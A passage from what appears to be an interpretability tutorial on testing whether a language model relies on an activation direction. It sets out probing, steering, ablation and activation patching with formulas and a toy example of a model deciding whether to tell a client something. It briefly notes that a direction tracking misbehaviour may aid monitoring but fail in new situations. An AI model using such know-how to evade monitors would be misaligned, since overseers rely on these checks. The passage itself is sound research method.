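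The last row is a fairer standard for the steering direction than 100%. Even replacing everything the model had computed at these tokens in one layer redirected only about a fifth of decisions. The model can still use the rest of its reasoning through attention, which would explain why changing the text worked so much better. At 3.6%, the steering direction did clearly worse than the full replacement, but most of the influence on the move probably came from elsewhere. Okcu and colleagues likewise say their results show only that the edits they tried did not reliably control the move, not that the model leaves the information unused.

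In Kwon's study of what users want from a reply, the accurate probe and the direction that failed to steer the model concerned the same property at the same layer, which makes the study a cleaner example in one respect. But the weights of a probe from a later layer did steer the model, so the failure was specific to one direction at one layer.

A direction that reliably accompanies misbehaviour may still be useful for monitoring, even if it doesn't help cause the misbehaviour. But in new situations, the two may no longer occur together.

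### Removing and swapping the direction

Neither prediction nor steering is enough to establish that a model uses a direction when it decides. Suppose that the activation at the colon in the client example has three entries, and that the model tells the client whenever

score = first entry + 5 × third entry

is positive. In ordinary runs, the first entry is 1 when the model will tell the client and −1 when it will keep quiet. The second entry always has the same value as the first but has no effect on the score. The third entry is always 0. The table shows what four tests would find for each entry, if the researcher tries to turn silence into disclosure in the second and fourth tests.

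| Test | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the choice from the entry | Always right | Always right | No better than guessing |
| Add 2 to the entry | Model tells | No change | Model tells |
| Set the entry to its average, 0 | Preference disappears | No change | No change |
| Copy the entry from a run where the model tells | Model tells | No change | No change |

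The second entry is a perfect probe but doesn't affect the decision. The third works for steering, but its value never varies in ordinary runs, so the model never uses it there. Adding 2 to it creates a state that doesn't otherwise occur. Only the first entry passes all four tests.

The third test is ablation, which removes a direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average activation, ablation changes the activation h to

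h′ = h − [(h − m) · u] u.

This sets the component along u to its average value and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. Some researchers set that component to zero instead, but zero may be far from anything the model normally produces, and the disturbance itself could change the answer.

The fourth test is activation patching. To swap only the component along u, the researcher takes one run in which the model keeps quiet and another in which it tells the client, and computes

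h′ = h_quiet + [(h_tell − h_quiet) · u] u.

The amount added is now the difference between the two runs rather than a value the researcher chose, which protects against false positives like the one the third entry produces under steering. Copying the whole activation as well shows how much influence passes through that position and layer in total, as in the 20.8% result for the grid.

A mean-difference direction can pass all these tests and still contain irrelevant parts. In the example, the direction is (2, 2, 0). Removing it eliminates the preference and swapping it changes the answer, but both effects come from the first entry alone. The researcher would have to test the two entries separately to discover that the second has no effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* traced the effect on the answer letters to one small component by splitting its social-norm directions this way.

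An ablation that leaves the decision unchanged is also ambiguous, because the model may have a second copy of the information. Components can also affect the decision only in combination, like the edibility and pet components in the hot dog example, so testing them one at a time can make both look unimportant.

Appended choices limit where a researcher can apply these tests. The two prompts in a letter pair have identical activations at the colon, so swapping between them there changes nothing. A swap at the letter can show how the appended choice affects the text that follows, but the prompt already contains the choice. To test the decision, the researcher needs prompts that differ before the colon and lead the model to choose different actions by itself. The researcher can still take the direction from letter pairs, then remove or swap it at the colon in these new prompts and compare the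 result with copying the whole activation.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, the mean-difference direction for an agent's next command did well in a comparison of this kind.
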